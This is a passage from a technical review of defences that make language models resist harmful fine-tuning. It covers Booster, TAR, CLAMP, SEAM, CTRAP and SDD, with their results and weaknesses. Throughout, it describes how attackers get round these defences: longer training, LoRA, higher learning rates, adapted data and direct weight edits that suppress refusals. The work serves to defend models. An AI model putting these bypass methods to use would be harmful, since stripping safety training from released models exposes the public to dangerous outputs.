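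### Settings that turn the defence against the provider

Booster can perform worse than no defence under some settings. Huang and colleagues varied $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ separately on SST2 with a harmful ratio of 0.1, where SFT scores 33.7.

| $\lambda$ (with $\alpha = 0.1$) | Harmful score (%) | $\alpha$ (with $\lambda = 5$) | Harmful score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.6 | 0 | 31.8 |
| 5 (default) | 8.3 | 0.01 | 4.7 |
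| 20 | 5.2 | 0.1 (default) | 8.3 |
| 50 | 23.4 | 0.5 | 72.4 |
| 100 | 77.2 | | |

The defaults weren't the best values on this test, which suggests that Huang and colleagues didn't choose them to improve its results. But protection drops sharply when $\lambda$ is set too high. Raising it from 20 to 100 increases the harmful score from 5.2 to 77.2, while accuracy on the customer's task stays above 93%.

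Huang and colleagues think that a very large $\lambda$ stops the model from learning the safe answers properly. The one-weight example allows a worse outcome, where a strong penalty pulls the model towards the flat region near the harmful minimum. These scores were all measured after the attack, so a score from before it would help show whether the model was already unsafe.

The step length $\alpha$ matters beyond its effect on the strength of the penalty. That strength is approximately $\lambda\alpha$, so $\alpha = 0.5$ with $\lambda = 5$ should behave like $\alpha = 0.1$ with $\lambda = 25$. But the first setting gave 72.4, while $\alpha = 0.1$ gave 5.2 with $\lambda = 20$ and 23.4 with $\lambda = 50$. A step of 0.5 is probably too long for the linear approximation to be accurate, or for the simulated step to resemble the small steps of real fine-tuning.

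The number of harmful examples has a threshold too:

| Harmful examples in the defence | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score (%) | 65.9 | 61.0 | 54.0 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Fifty harmful examples were enough, which is encouraging for a provider that doesn't want to collect thousands. With 20 or fewer, the model ended up far less safe than with plain alignment. According to Huang and colleagues, so few examples can't represent the harmful step accurately. That would explain why the defence didn't help, but not why it made the model less safe. Over 10,000 training steps with ten harmful examples each, every example in a set of 20 comes up about 5,000 times. The model may have memorised them, which would satisfy the penalty because a loss near zero has almost no slope.

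The last entry uses 5,000 harmful examples, the same number as the main experiment, but its score is 4.0 instead of 8.3. This gap gives an idea of the noise, so small differences among the good settings mean little, though chance can't explain scores above 70.

Reducing the number of safe answers weakens Booster more. When Huang and colleagues used 500 alignment examples instead of 5,000, Booster's harmful score under the default attack was 26.6. Nguyen and colleagues cut both datasets from about 5,000 examples to 1,000, and the average harmful score over three tasks rose from 13.1 to 39.3.

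A provider can't tune these settings for each customer. Huang and colleagues say that the best settings differ between tasks and that it is hard to find one set that suits them all. They used the same settings for every task in their comparison.

### Cost

Computing three gradients per step slows Booster's safety training. Huang and colleagues measured 1.86 hours for Booster, compared with 0.54 for SFT, 1.06 for Vaccine and 2.69 for RepNoise. Peak memory was 57.9 GB for Booster and 49.3 GB for SFT. *Antibody* reports a larger gap in training time, with 5.09 hours for Booster and 1.00 for SFT. Neither team found any increase in the resources needed for the customer's fine-tuning.

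### Combining Booster with Vaccine

Vaccine disturbs the hidden states and Booster simulates a change to the weights, so a provider can do both in one training step. Huang and colleagues replaced the alignment loss in Booster's objective with Vaccine's worst-case version:

$$\min_w \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} f_\epsilon(w) + \lambda\big(h(w) - h(w')\big)$$

Here $f_\epsilon$ is the alignment loss with the perturbation $\epsilon$ added to the hidden states. Since $\epsilon$ doesn't appear in Booster's penalty, the worst perturbation is the same as in Vaccine. Each step needs four passes through the model instead of three.

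With 500 alignment examples, the average harmful score over five dataset sizes was 62.1 for Vaccine, 45.1 for Booster and 41.2 for the two combined. The combination had the lowest score at every size, but with 2,500 customer examples its score was still 68.7. Its average accuracy was 0.7 points lower than that of Booster alone.

Adding Lisa, a defence at the fine-tuning stage, reduced harmfulness much more. On GSM8K, it lowered Booster's average harmful score across four harmful ratios from 11.5 to 1.9. It also lowered accuracy from 18.1% to 13.8%, a loss of about a quarter of the correct answers.

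*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, a workshop paper from November 2026, revisited the pairing of Vaccine and Booster under the name VaccineBooster. It reports two measurements, where most studies give one harmful score. The first is a content score from OpenAI's moderation service, on a scale from 0 (safest) to 1. The second is the share of answers that contain a refusal phrase. The attack used 500 harmful examples and no benign data. Before the attack, every model refused all ten test prompts.

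| Defence | Moderation score after attack | Refusals after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | 0.411 | 30% |
| Booster only | 0.401 | 50% |
| VaccineBooster | 0.315 | 20% |
| VaccineBooster, repeated | 0.329 | 40% |

VaccineBooster produced the safest content by moderation score, while Booster alone kept the most refusals. A model can stop refusing and still give an answer with little harmful content, or refuse often but give seriously harmful answers when it doesn't. The moderation score might matter more to a provider accountable for what its models write, and the refusal rate to one that has promised customers a visible refusal.

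The study's third measure, a count of words associated with harm, was misleading. It improved after the attack for both VaccineBooster and Booster alone, even though the first had lost most of its refusals and the second had lost half. Refusals often contain words such as "illegal" and "harmful", so a model that refused less often looked safer.

The evidence that the two defences protect different things is much weaker. With ten prompts, the gap between 50% and 20% is five refusals against two, which isn't statistically significant, and repeating the VaccineBooster run removed most of the gap. Strengthening the Vaccine part tended to lower the moderation score, mainly at the highest strength, but strengthening the Booster part had no consistent effect on refusals. The Booster part was also extremely weak, with $\lambda = 0.001$ where Huang and colleagues had used 5. In their experiments even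 $\lambda = 0.1$ left a harmful score of 25.6, so the "Booster only" model may have behaved much like one with plain alignment, which the study didn't test.

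## TAR: simulating whole attacks during safety training

Booster simulates only one harmful step, so its training doesn't control the harmful loss further from the released weights. TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, simulates a whole fine-tuning run and trains the original weights so that the model still fails at the harmful task afterwards. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues designed it for released models in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which they presented at ICLR 2025.

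### Meta-learning in reverse

Meta-learning means training a model to be good at learning. It uses two nested loops. The inner loop copies the model and trains the copy briefly on a sample task. The outer loop measures how well the copy did and adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will do better after the same training. After many rounds, the original weights are a good starting point for many tasks, so the model can learn a new one from a few examples.

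Immunization reverses the goal, so the outer loop searches for starting weights from which harmful training works poorly. Henderson and colleagues had done this with a small BERT-style model. TAR applies the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model with eight billion weights.

The provider first adds an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to withstand fine-tuning. To restrict dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to turn each piece of hazardous text into a fixed random vector. For refusals, they kept the model's existing safety training. Each round of TAR then goes as follows:

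1. The provider picks an attack from a prepared set and runs it on the model for 64 steps.
2. At regular points along the run, such as every fourth step, the provider measures how well the safeguard has survived, using text the simulated attacker didn't train on, and computes a gradient.
3. The provider returns to the original weights and updates them with these gradients, plus one that protects ordinary ability.

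Measuring at many points lets one run stand in for attacks of many lengths. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ denotes the original weights, $\text{attack}(\theta)$ the weights after a simulated attack, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over attacks. The tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the safeguard has survived. The retain loss is

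$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2$$

Here $x$ is harmless text, $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss on it, and $h$ stands for the hidden states. The second term keeps the model's hidden states close to those of the starting model, $\theta_0$.

### Choosing the tamper-resistance loss

The obvious choice for $L_{\text{TR}}$ is the negative of the attacker's loss, which Henderson and colleagues had used, but it has two problems. Tamirisa and colleagues found that the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, but the loss stayed low later in the run, so an attacker could succeed by training for longer. The attacker's loss also has no upper limit, so maximising it can make training diverge, as Huang and colleagues found when they tried something similar for Booster.

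For dangerous knowledge, TAR instead maximises entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. Suppose there are four possible words. A model that gives 97% to a wrong word and 1% to each of the others has a high loss of 4.6 on the right word, but an entropy of only 0.17. A model that gives each word 25% has a lower loss, 1.39, but the highest possible entropy, also 1.39. Maximising the attacker's loss therefore favours the first model, which is confidently wrong, while maximising entropy favours the second. When TAR maximised entropy, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high throughout the simulated run.

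TAR needs a different loss for refusals, because a model that answers at random isn't refusing. It uses the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method based on pairs of better and worse answers. This loss is low when the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

### An affordable gradient

The outer loop needs to know how changing the original weights would change the attacked model. If the attack adds a change $\Delta(\theta)$ to the weights, the exact gradient is

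$$\Big(I + \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\top} \nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta + \Delta)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Calculating the derivative of $\Delta$ would mean tracing the effect of each weight through all 64 steps. TAR treats $\Delta$ as fixed, which leaves only $\nabla L_{\text{TR}}$ at the attacked weights. Booster takes the same shortcut for its single step.

The shortcut is less accurate over a long attack. Suppose a model has one weight, and each step removes 5% of its distance to the harmful minimum. Moving the starting point by 1 then moves the result of a one-step attack by 0.95, but the result of a 64-step attack by only $0.95^{64}$, or about 0.04. The shortcut treats both as 1. Where the attacker's loss is flat, moving the starting point moves the result by nearly the same amount, so the shortcut may become more accurate as the defence starts to work.

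### Results on dangerous knowledge

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity using WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to weapons on which guessing scores 25%. They attacked the biosecurity model in 26 ways and the other two in 24, usually for 500 steps, and repeated each attack three times. The table compares TAR with LLMU, an unlearning method whose average score after the attacks was the lowest of the other methods tested. The last two columns show general knowledge before any attack, measured on MMLU subjects unrelated to the hazard.

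| Domain | WMDP, no defence (%) | WMDP, TAR before attacks (%) | WMDP, TAR after attacks (%) | WMDP, LLMU after attacks (%) | MMLU, no defence (%) | MMLU, TAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

After the attacks, TAR models scored much closer to guessing than LLMU models did. But TAR did poorly on the stability condition, lowering MMLU scores by an average of 10.6 points. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU too, so the biosecurity model lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing before anyone attacked it.

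The provider can trade some resistance to attacks for general capability by lowering $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$. Reducing it from 4 to 1 in the biosecurity experiment raised MMLU from 54.7 to 62.5, but also raised the average WMDP score after attacks from 35.2 to 39.9. Many providers would probably prefer the lower value.

The average also hides differences between attacks. Two of the 26 biosecurity attacks used only harmless data. Two others used LoRA, and Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's robustness varied against LoRA and against some learning rates that were not simulated in training. The simulated attacks all changed every weight in the model, so they did not include LoRA. This omission matters to any fine-tuning service that uses LoRA.

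The test attacks weren't fully independent of the defence either. One attack that combined harmless and hazardous data broke early versions of TAR, raising the WMDP score to 58.7%. Adding a 64-step version of this attack to those simulated during training cut that score to 29.7%, and cut the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. Known weaknesses can therefore be repaired, but TAR's main result depends partly on having trained against a version of one of the test attacks.

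The biosecurity model could still learn from harmless data. After fine-tuning on economics texts, its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose by only two points. Tamirisa and colleagues didn't give an undefended model the same training, so we can't tell whether TAR slowed the learning. They also warn that when TAR resists an attack, the model's general knowledge is low afterwards, even if the hazardous text got into the fine-tuning data by accident.

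### Weaker results on refusals

TAR did much worse in the refusal experiment, which is closer to the usual harmful fine-tuning problem. Tamirisa and colleagues attacked each model in five ways with 541 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. They then measured how often jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) succeeded.

| Model | Jailbreak success before attacks (%) | Jailbreak success after attacks (%) | Conversation score before attacks (out of 10) |
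|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.7 | 72.5 | 8.1 |
| TAR | 31.4 | 63.9 | 6.3 |
| RepNoise (on Llama-2-7B) | 18.8 | 74.5 | 6.2 |

TAR lowered the success rate after fine-tuning by 8.6 points but more than doubled it before fine-tuning. A provider would release a less safe and less capable model in exchange for a modest gain if someone attacked it. The refusal version had only 100 rounds of training, compared with 750 for the dangerous-knowledge version, so more training might have helped.

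### How many steps to simulate

Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR with 8, 16, 32 and 64 simulated steps, then attacked each for 1,000 steps. With longer simulations, the attacker's loss stayed high for longer. In one test of the 64-step version, the loss never fell below 7, so the model gave each token of hazardous text a typical probability of less than 0.1%. LLMU, by comparison, lost its protection in under 20 steps.

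Protection can therefore last well beyond the simulated attack, but not reliably. In five repeats of a 1,000-step attack, each with the data in a different order, the loss stayed high for the first 500 steps and then varied between runs. An outside re-evaluation had pointed out this problem, which did not show up in the original tests because a software bug made them reuse data orders from TAR's training.

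Longer simulations take much more compute. With one 64-step attack in each of 750 rounds, the provider runs 48,000 simulated steps to resist attacks of about 500 steps. Lengthening the simulated attack by one step adds 750 steps to the provider's total, while an attacker who trains for one more step runs only that step. TAR needed eight graphics cards with 80 GB of memory each, whereas Booster's peak memory use would fit on one. Part of that difference arises because TAR trains all the weights instead of using LoRA.

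Zloczower and colleagues describe Booster and TAR as versions of the same defence, which trains the model against a simulated future attack. They argue that an attacker who has seen the released weights can always choose a longer run than the simulated one. Their own tests, which didn't include TAR, used an attack of 3,375 steps. If TAR's protection always lasted about eight times as long as its simulation, TAR would have to simulate more than 400 steps per round to resist that attack.

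A fine-tuning service could match the simulation length to the longest run it allows, though ordinary jobs often need thousands of steps. Simulating one step may be a sensible compromise when computing power is scarce. Comparing one-step and longer simulations across papers is difficult because "TAR" doesn't always refer to the same method. Hossain and colleagues found that the version in T-Vaccine's published code simulates only one step and uses a simpler optimizer, so a poor result for "TAR" in another paper may not apply to the original.

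### CLAMP: limiting the rest of the attack

Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics* that real users train for thousands of updates and so overcome defences built on short simulations. Their method, CLAMP, is meant to limit an attacker's progress beyond the steps it simulates. It makes harmful training contractive, meaning each update is smaller than the last.

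Papernotes, in an unsigned summary under the same title, gives the mathematics. If every update is at most $c$ times as long as the one before, with $c < 1$, then the distance the attacker can still travel after $K$ simulated steps is at most

$$\|u_K\|\,(1 + c + c^2 + \dots) = \frac{\|u_K\|}{1 - c}$$

where $u_K$ is the next update. If that update has length 0.01 and $c$ is 0.9, the attacker can move at most 0.1 further, however long the training lasts. With $c = 0.999$, the limit is 10. CLAMP converts this distance into a limit on how much further the harmful loss can fall. It then trains the model to reduce that limit along with the drop during the simulated steps. Further terms keep $c$ below a target, make the loss surface more curved in the directions the attacker takes, and keep the harmful loss high at the start.

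Gradient descent contracts in this way inside a bowl, where the loss surface curves upward in every direction. CLAMP therefore seems to work by putting the model in a bowl whose lowest point still has a high harmful loss. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* describes a related approach, in which harmful training gets stuck in a poor minimum. Trapping the model this way differs from Booster's plateau, where steps barely reduce the harmful loss but don't necessarily shrink.

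The limit holds only near the released weights, and it isn't guaranteed even there. CLAMP estimates $c$ by testing a few directions, so an untested direction could contract less or not at all. A larger learning rate can also break the contraction. In a bowl with curvature 10, ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05 halves the distance to the bottom at each step, but a rate of 0.3 doubles it, so the model keeps moving farther away.

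Sarker and colleagues tested CLAMP on image classifiers, image generators and language models. According to Papernotes, CLAMP reduced a classifier's accuracy on a stand-in harmful task, recognising car models, by 29% after 10 epochs and 24% after 50. The reduction from a rival method based on condition numbers fell from 8% to under 2%. CLAMP's protection lasted, but the attacker still reached about three-quarters of the accuracy possible without it.

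Li and colleagues, one of whom also co-authored the CLAMP paper, later retested CLAMP on Stable Diffusion. It reduced the model's ability to learn a forbidden painting style by an average of 29.5% across five artists at the original learning rate, and by 9.2% at ten times that rate. The weaker protection at the higher rate fits the bowl explanation but doesn't confirm it, because IMMA's protection also shrank, and IMMA isn't designed to produce contraction.

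The evidence that CLAMP works on language models is much weaker. Papernotes reports that harmful tuning failed 31.75% of the time on Mistral 7B with CLAMP and 29.52% with Booster. On a Llama model with one billion weights, the figures were 26.4% and 25.4%. The results for longer training cover only image models, so they don't show whether CLAMP's main advantage carries over to language models.

Li and colleagues also tested CLAMP on three language models with at most about two billion weights. After ordinary harmful tuning, classifiers marked between 0.56% and 4.81% of the answers as harmful. For one of the models, the published figures imply a rate of only about 6% without CLAMP, so the attack was already weak and the low rate with CLAMP is not strong evidence of protection. When the researchers adapted the attacker's data to the released model, the rate with CLAMP rose to between 59.84%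 and 82.34%. For the model with the 6% rate, one classifier then marked 59.8% of answers as harmful with CLAMP and 57.8% without it.

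## SEAM, CTRAP and SDD: models that lose general ability when tuned for harm

TAR and CLAMP are designed to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour even during long training, but stronger or different attacks still succeed. In 2025, three research groups instead accepted that harmful fine-tuning might remove a model's refusals, and tried to make the same training ruin its general abilities, leaving the attacker with a useless model. Henderson and colleagues' self-destructing models resisted one forbidden task and kept working on others, whereas the 2025 models are meant to stop working altogether. Rosati and colleagues' small demonstration had ended in this kind of collapse, but their model also failed to learn a harmless task. The newer methods are designed so that only harmful training causes the collapse.

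### SEAM: opposing gradients

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, built SEAM around the directions of two gradients. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the harmful loss and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on ordinary instructions with good answers. SEAM trains the model to lower the cosine similarity between them:

$$L_{\text{sd}} = \cos(g_h, g_b) = \frac{g_h^{\top} g_b}{\|g_h\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

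The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. An attacker's step against $g_h$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the benign loss by about $-\eta\, g_h^{\top} g_b$, so when the cosine is negative, training the model for harm also makes it worse at benign tasks.

Suppose a model has two weights, with $g_h = (3, 4)$ and $g_b = (4, 3)$. The cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. With $\eta = 0.01$, one harmful step lowers the harmful loss by 0.25 and the benign loss by 0.24, so the attack doesn't reduce the model's general ability. If SEAM reverses the benign gradient to $(-4, -3)$, the same harmful step still lowers the harmful loss by 0.25 but raises the benign loss by 0.24. A step on benign data now also raises the harmful loss.

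The full objective has two more terms:

$$L = L_{\text{unlearn}} + \alpha L_{\text{refuse}} + \beta L_{\text{sd}}, \qquad \alpha = 1,\ \beta = 0.01$$

The first term raises the harmful loss at every layer, as RepNoise does, so an attack needs more steps and each extra step does more damage to the model. The second term is the ordinary loss on refusals that GPT-4o wrote for the same harmful prompts. Without this term, the model's abilities fell almost to the level of guessing even before any attack.

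Minimising a cosine between gradients requires the Hessian. SEAM estimates its effect by moving the weights slightly and computing the gradients again:

$$\nabla L_{\text{sd}} \approx \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\frac{g_h(w + \epsilon\delta_h) - g_h(w)}{\|g_h(w)\|} + \frac{g_b(w + \epsilon\delta_b) - g_b(w)}{\|g_b(w)\|}\right)$$

With both gradients scaled to length 1, $\delta_h$ is the part of the benign gradient at right angles to the harmful one, and $\delta_b$ is the part of the harmful gradient at right angles to the benign one. Wang and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.001$. Much smaller or larger values either damaged the model before any attack or weakened the trap.

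### When SEAM's trap opens

The main experiments used the safety-trained Llama2-7B-chat, with 4,000 examples each of harmful answers, refusals and ordinary instructions. The attack trained the model on 1,000 other harmful examples for 250 steps. The harmful score is the measure used in the RepNoise experiments, given as a percentage. Ability is average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives roughly 25%. Before the attack, the undefended model scored 51.6 on ability and the SEAM model about 51. The figures below are averages over 20 runs.

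| Learning rate | Harmful score, undefended | Ability, undefended (%) | Harmful score, SEAM | Ability, SEAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$ | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Up to a learning rate of $8\times10^{-5}$, ability declines steadily, but the model still works. In sample answers at $5\times10^{-5}$, it politely refused. Between $8\times10^{-5}$ and $1\times10^{-4}$ the model collapses completely, and its answers turn into strings of short words and punctuation. SEAM therefore behaves like an ordinary resistance method against weak attacks and relies on collapse against strong ones. The collapse matters, because when Wang and colleagues cut $\beta$ to 0.0001, the attack at $1\times10^{-4}$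 produced a harmful score of 67.5 and left ability at 47.3.

A low learning rate doesn't prevent the collapse if training lasts long enough. At $5\times10^{-6}$, ability was 40.5 after 2,500 steps and 25.7 after 12,500. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a crude measure of how far an attack can move the weights. In the table and these longer runs, every attack with a product of 0.025 or more destroyed the model's general ability, while every attack at 0.020 or less left the model working. LoRA attacks caused less damage, with ability at 43.6 or above and harmful scores below 9. A fine-tuning service would probably use LoRA, so attacks through it might never trigger the full collapse.

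Wang and colleagues call a model compromised if its harmful score exceeds 10 while its ability stays above 30. No attack in their main comparison crossed that line, but three results elsewhere in the paper do:

- On Llama3-3b at $1\times10^{-4}$, the harmful score was 17.5 and ability 40.4.
- On Llama3-8b at $5\times10^{-5}$, they were 12.6 and 35.5.
- When the defence used seven of the 14 BeaverTails categories and the attack used the others, the weakest attack gave 11.7 and 49.7.

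The undefended models were far more harmful after the same attacks, with scores of 77.4, 78.0 and 27.1, so SEAM still helped. But in the third result, the trap failed to generalize in the setting where it has the least effect, because a weak attack on an unfamiliar kind of harm left nearly all the model's ability intact. Stronger attacks on the unfamiliar categories did lower ability, and the models' harmful scores after them were 1.5 or less.

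SEAM is also less stable on newer models. Before any attack, it lowered Llama3-8b's general ability score from 61.5 to 55.2, but Llama2's by less than a point. The trap also responds only to training. A direct edit to the weights that suppresses refusals succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM and 99% against the undefended model. Adding more varied refusals to the safety training cut the success rate to 36%. Developers who release weights can't prevent such edits, though hosted services don't allow them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested SEAM and TAR and found that simple attacks work against both.

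### CTRAP: a collapse one step away

*CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) responds to the failure of methods that try to erase harmful knowledge. In its tests, RepNoise and a second erasure method slowed harmful fine-tuning at first, but within about 400 steps the models were about as harmful as undefended ones. Yi and colleagues attribute this to general adaptability, which lets a capable model quickly relearn whatever the defence removed, and conclude that the defence should attack that adaptability.

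CTRAP simulates one harmful step, as Booster does, but imposes a different requirement on the weights it reaches. With $f$ the alignment loss and $h$ the harmful loss, it minimises

$$f(w) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(w - \alpha\nabla h(w)\big)$$

The collapse loss measures how far the model is from repeating one fixed word, "error", whatever the conversation:

$$\ell_{\text{collapse}}(w) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_w(\text{error} \mid x, y_{<t})$$

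Here $x$ is an ordinary prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the part of its answer before position $t$. If the model gives "error" a probability of 90% at every position, the loss is about 0.1. If the probability is one in a million, as it might be for a working model, the loss is 13.8. Training therefore favors weights where the model behaves normally but a small change in the harmful direction makes it print "error".

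Yi and colleagues attacked Gemma2-9B with purely harmful datasets of different sizes, using LoRA for 20 epochs at a low learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The table gives harmful scores (%), measured as in the Booster experiments.

| Harmful examples | SFT | Booster | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 22.6 | 16.4 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 43.8 | 47.1 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 58.2 | 60.8 | 7.2 |
| 500 | 65.5 | 66.9 | 11.3 |

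CTRAP is clearly the best of the three. It averaged 5.2 over these attacks. It also averaged 10.4 on Llama2-7B and 1.5 on Qwen2-7B, compared with 34.2 and 22.4 for SFT. But its score on Gemma2-9B rose with the largest datasets. If the model were collapsing completely, harder attacks should push the score towards zero, as they did with SEAM.

The paper's main text supports the claim of collapse with a loss curve and a sample answer, not with scores on an ability test. The sample answer begins "There are no" and then repeats "error". The loss curve is confusing because Yi and colleagues say the collapse loss rises sharply during harmful tuning, but by their formula it should fall as the model starts printing "error".

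Zloczower and colleagues did measure ability, and their results are much less favourable. At their highest learning rate, their attack on Zephyr-7B raised the CTRAP model's harmfulness from 0.028 to 0.521 but lowered its ability score only from 0.574 to 0.501. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is for the harmful request, so a model that printed "error" couldn't score 0.521. This was a single run, with a learning rate ten times as high as Yi and colleagues used and more than three times as many steps as their longest attack. Still, if harmful training makes a CTRAP model lose general ability, this heavier training should have made it lose more.

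In that run, ability fell by about 13%, just over the 10% that Hossain and colleagues allow in a successful attack, though they use a different test. When they relaxed their limit to 20%, they found more harmful models. The choice of limit can therefore decide whether a defence that relies on lost ability is judged to have worked.

### SDD: fluent answers to the wrong question

*SDD* uses only ordinary supervised training, with no simulated attack or new loss function. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) built the training data by pairing each of 8,000 harmful prompts, from 14 categories, with a good answer to an unrelated question. A request for help with bullying a child online might be paired with a short biography of J. K. Rowling. They checked each pair with a model that measures similarity of meaning, and drew another answer if the first was too relevant.

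SDD is based on the argument that harmful fine-tuning makes the attacker's answer more likely at the expense of the answer the model would have given. An ordinary aligned model would have refused, so the attack only removes refusals. An SDD model would have responded with good writing instead, so the attack should suppress good writing in general.

The last step is doubtful. A model trained not to describe J. K. Rowling when asked about bullying may still describe her just as well when asked about her. Chen and colleagues offer a theorem that conditions exist under which harmful tuning lowers general ability, but it covers only a simplified model. The final condition in the printed proof can't hold, because it requires a sum of positive quantities to be less than zero. The theorem might still be true, but it doesn't depend on pairing prompts with irrelevant answers.

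Chen and colleagues tested SDD by fine-tuning Llama2-7B-chat on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples. After 100 examples, the undefended model gave answers with the highest harm rating to 80.0% of the test prompts, while the SDD model gave none. The defence used prompts from BeaverTails and the attacks used other data, so this is some evidence that the defence generalizes. SDD was weaker on the version of Llama2-7B without safety training, where the rate after 100 examples was 18.1%, compared with 43.3% for the undefended model.

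These rates count only answers with the top rating. On the full scale from 1 to 5, the SDD model averaged 2.14 before any attack and the undefended chat model 1.06. Irrelevant answers seem to get worse (higher) ratings than refusals. They would also confuse a user whose harmless question the model mistook for a harmful one. Chen and colleagues made a variant that refuses before giving the irrelevant answer, and they report that it resists attacks about as well.

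After harmful tuning, the SDD chat model's score fell from 47.0 to 29.3 on MMLU, close to guessing, and from 33.0 to 13.8 on OpenBookQA. The comparison lacks an undefended model tuned on the same harmful data, so it can't show how much of the loss is due to SDD. Zloczower and colleagues also tested SDD. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the undefended model reached a harmfulness score of 0.528, and all six defended models, including SDD and CTRAP, scored between 0.515 and 0.527, which is again too high for useless answers.

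### A few harmful examples in a customer's file

A model that deliberately collapses under harmful fine-tuning meets the resistance condition, but a customer who carelessly includes some harmful data has still paid for a working model. It therefore matters a lot whether fine-tuning on mostly harmless data triggers the collapse.

Tuning on harmless data does not trigger this loss of ability. After SEAM, Llama2 reached 94.4% on SST2 and 17.3% on GSM8K, compared with 94.0% and 18.8% for the undefended model. CTRAP's average accuracy over three models matched SFT's on GSM8K and was within a point of it on SST2 and news sorting. An SDD chat model tuned on ordinary conversations gained two points on MMLU. Wang and colleagues also tuned the SEAM model on a harder case, 2,000 harmless prompts about sensitive subjects. Its general ability rose slightly, its wrongful refusals of safe test prompts fell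 from 16% to 8%, and it still refused 98% of unsafe ones.

The two-weight example suggests why a few harmful examples in a customer's data might do little damage. If a fifth of the batch is harmful, the benign majority determines the direction of the combined step, which lowers the benign loss by about 0.15 and raises the harmful loss by about 0.14. This depends on the two gradients having similar lengths, but SEAM raises the harmful loss, which could make harmful gradients longer. If they were four times as long as the benign ones, the same batch would lower the benign loss by less than 0.01, and the model would hardly improve at the customer's task.

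The one direct test is reassuring. Wang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into ordinary instructions and trained at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. With a harmful ratio of 0.2, the SEAM model's harmful score was 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model, and its ability score was 50.8, compared with 51.5. Ability barely changed, although they describe the result as a graceful loss of ability that grows with contamination. The customer would get a working model that remained mostly safe. However, the test measured general knowledge, not how well the model learned the customer's own task.

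There is less evidence for the other two methods. On SST2 data with a harmful ratio of 0.25, CTRAP held Gemma2-9B's harmful score to 3.3, compared with 28.4 for SFT. Yi and colleagues say that mixed data still activates the trap, but more gradually. Their main results for mixed data don't include accuracy on SST2, so the low score could come from a safe model or a partly broken one. Chen and colleagues tested SDD on harmful data and on benign data, but not on a mixture.

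If the model did collapse, further training wouldn't repair it. Wang and colleagues trained a collapsed SEAM model on 10,000 examples for 50 epochs, and its ability score never rose above 25.8. The provider would still have the original weights, so it could remove the bad examples and rerun the job, but the customer would lose time and perhaps the fee. Partial damage is worse, because a customer who tests only one task might not notice that the model has become weaker at everything else. When contamination is accidental, a defence that only keeps the model refusing harmful requests is better for both the provider and the customer. Collapse is worth its risks only against someone who is trying to build a harmful model, and outside tests of CTRAP and SDD suggest that a determined attacker can often avoid it.

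## Reshaping the harmful loss surface: condition numbers and plateaus

Booster slows harmful fine-tuning by flattening the harmful loss around the released weights, and RepNoise seems to do the same by accident. Another line of work starts from optimization theory, which relates training speed to how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Researchers first tried to make that curvature very uneven for harmful tasks, and later work found that a flat region also matters.

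### Steep in one direction, gentle in another

Consider a loss with two weights:

$$L(x, y) = \frac{x^2 + 100y^2}{2}$$

Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes as a weight moves. Here it is 1 in the $x$ direction and 100 in the $y$ direction, so the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, is 100.

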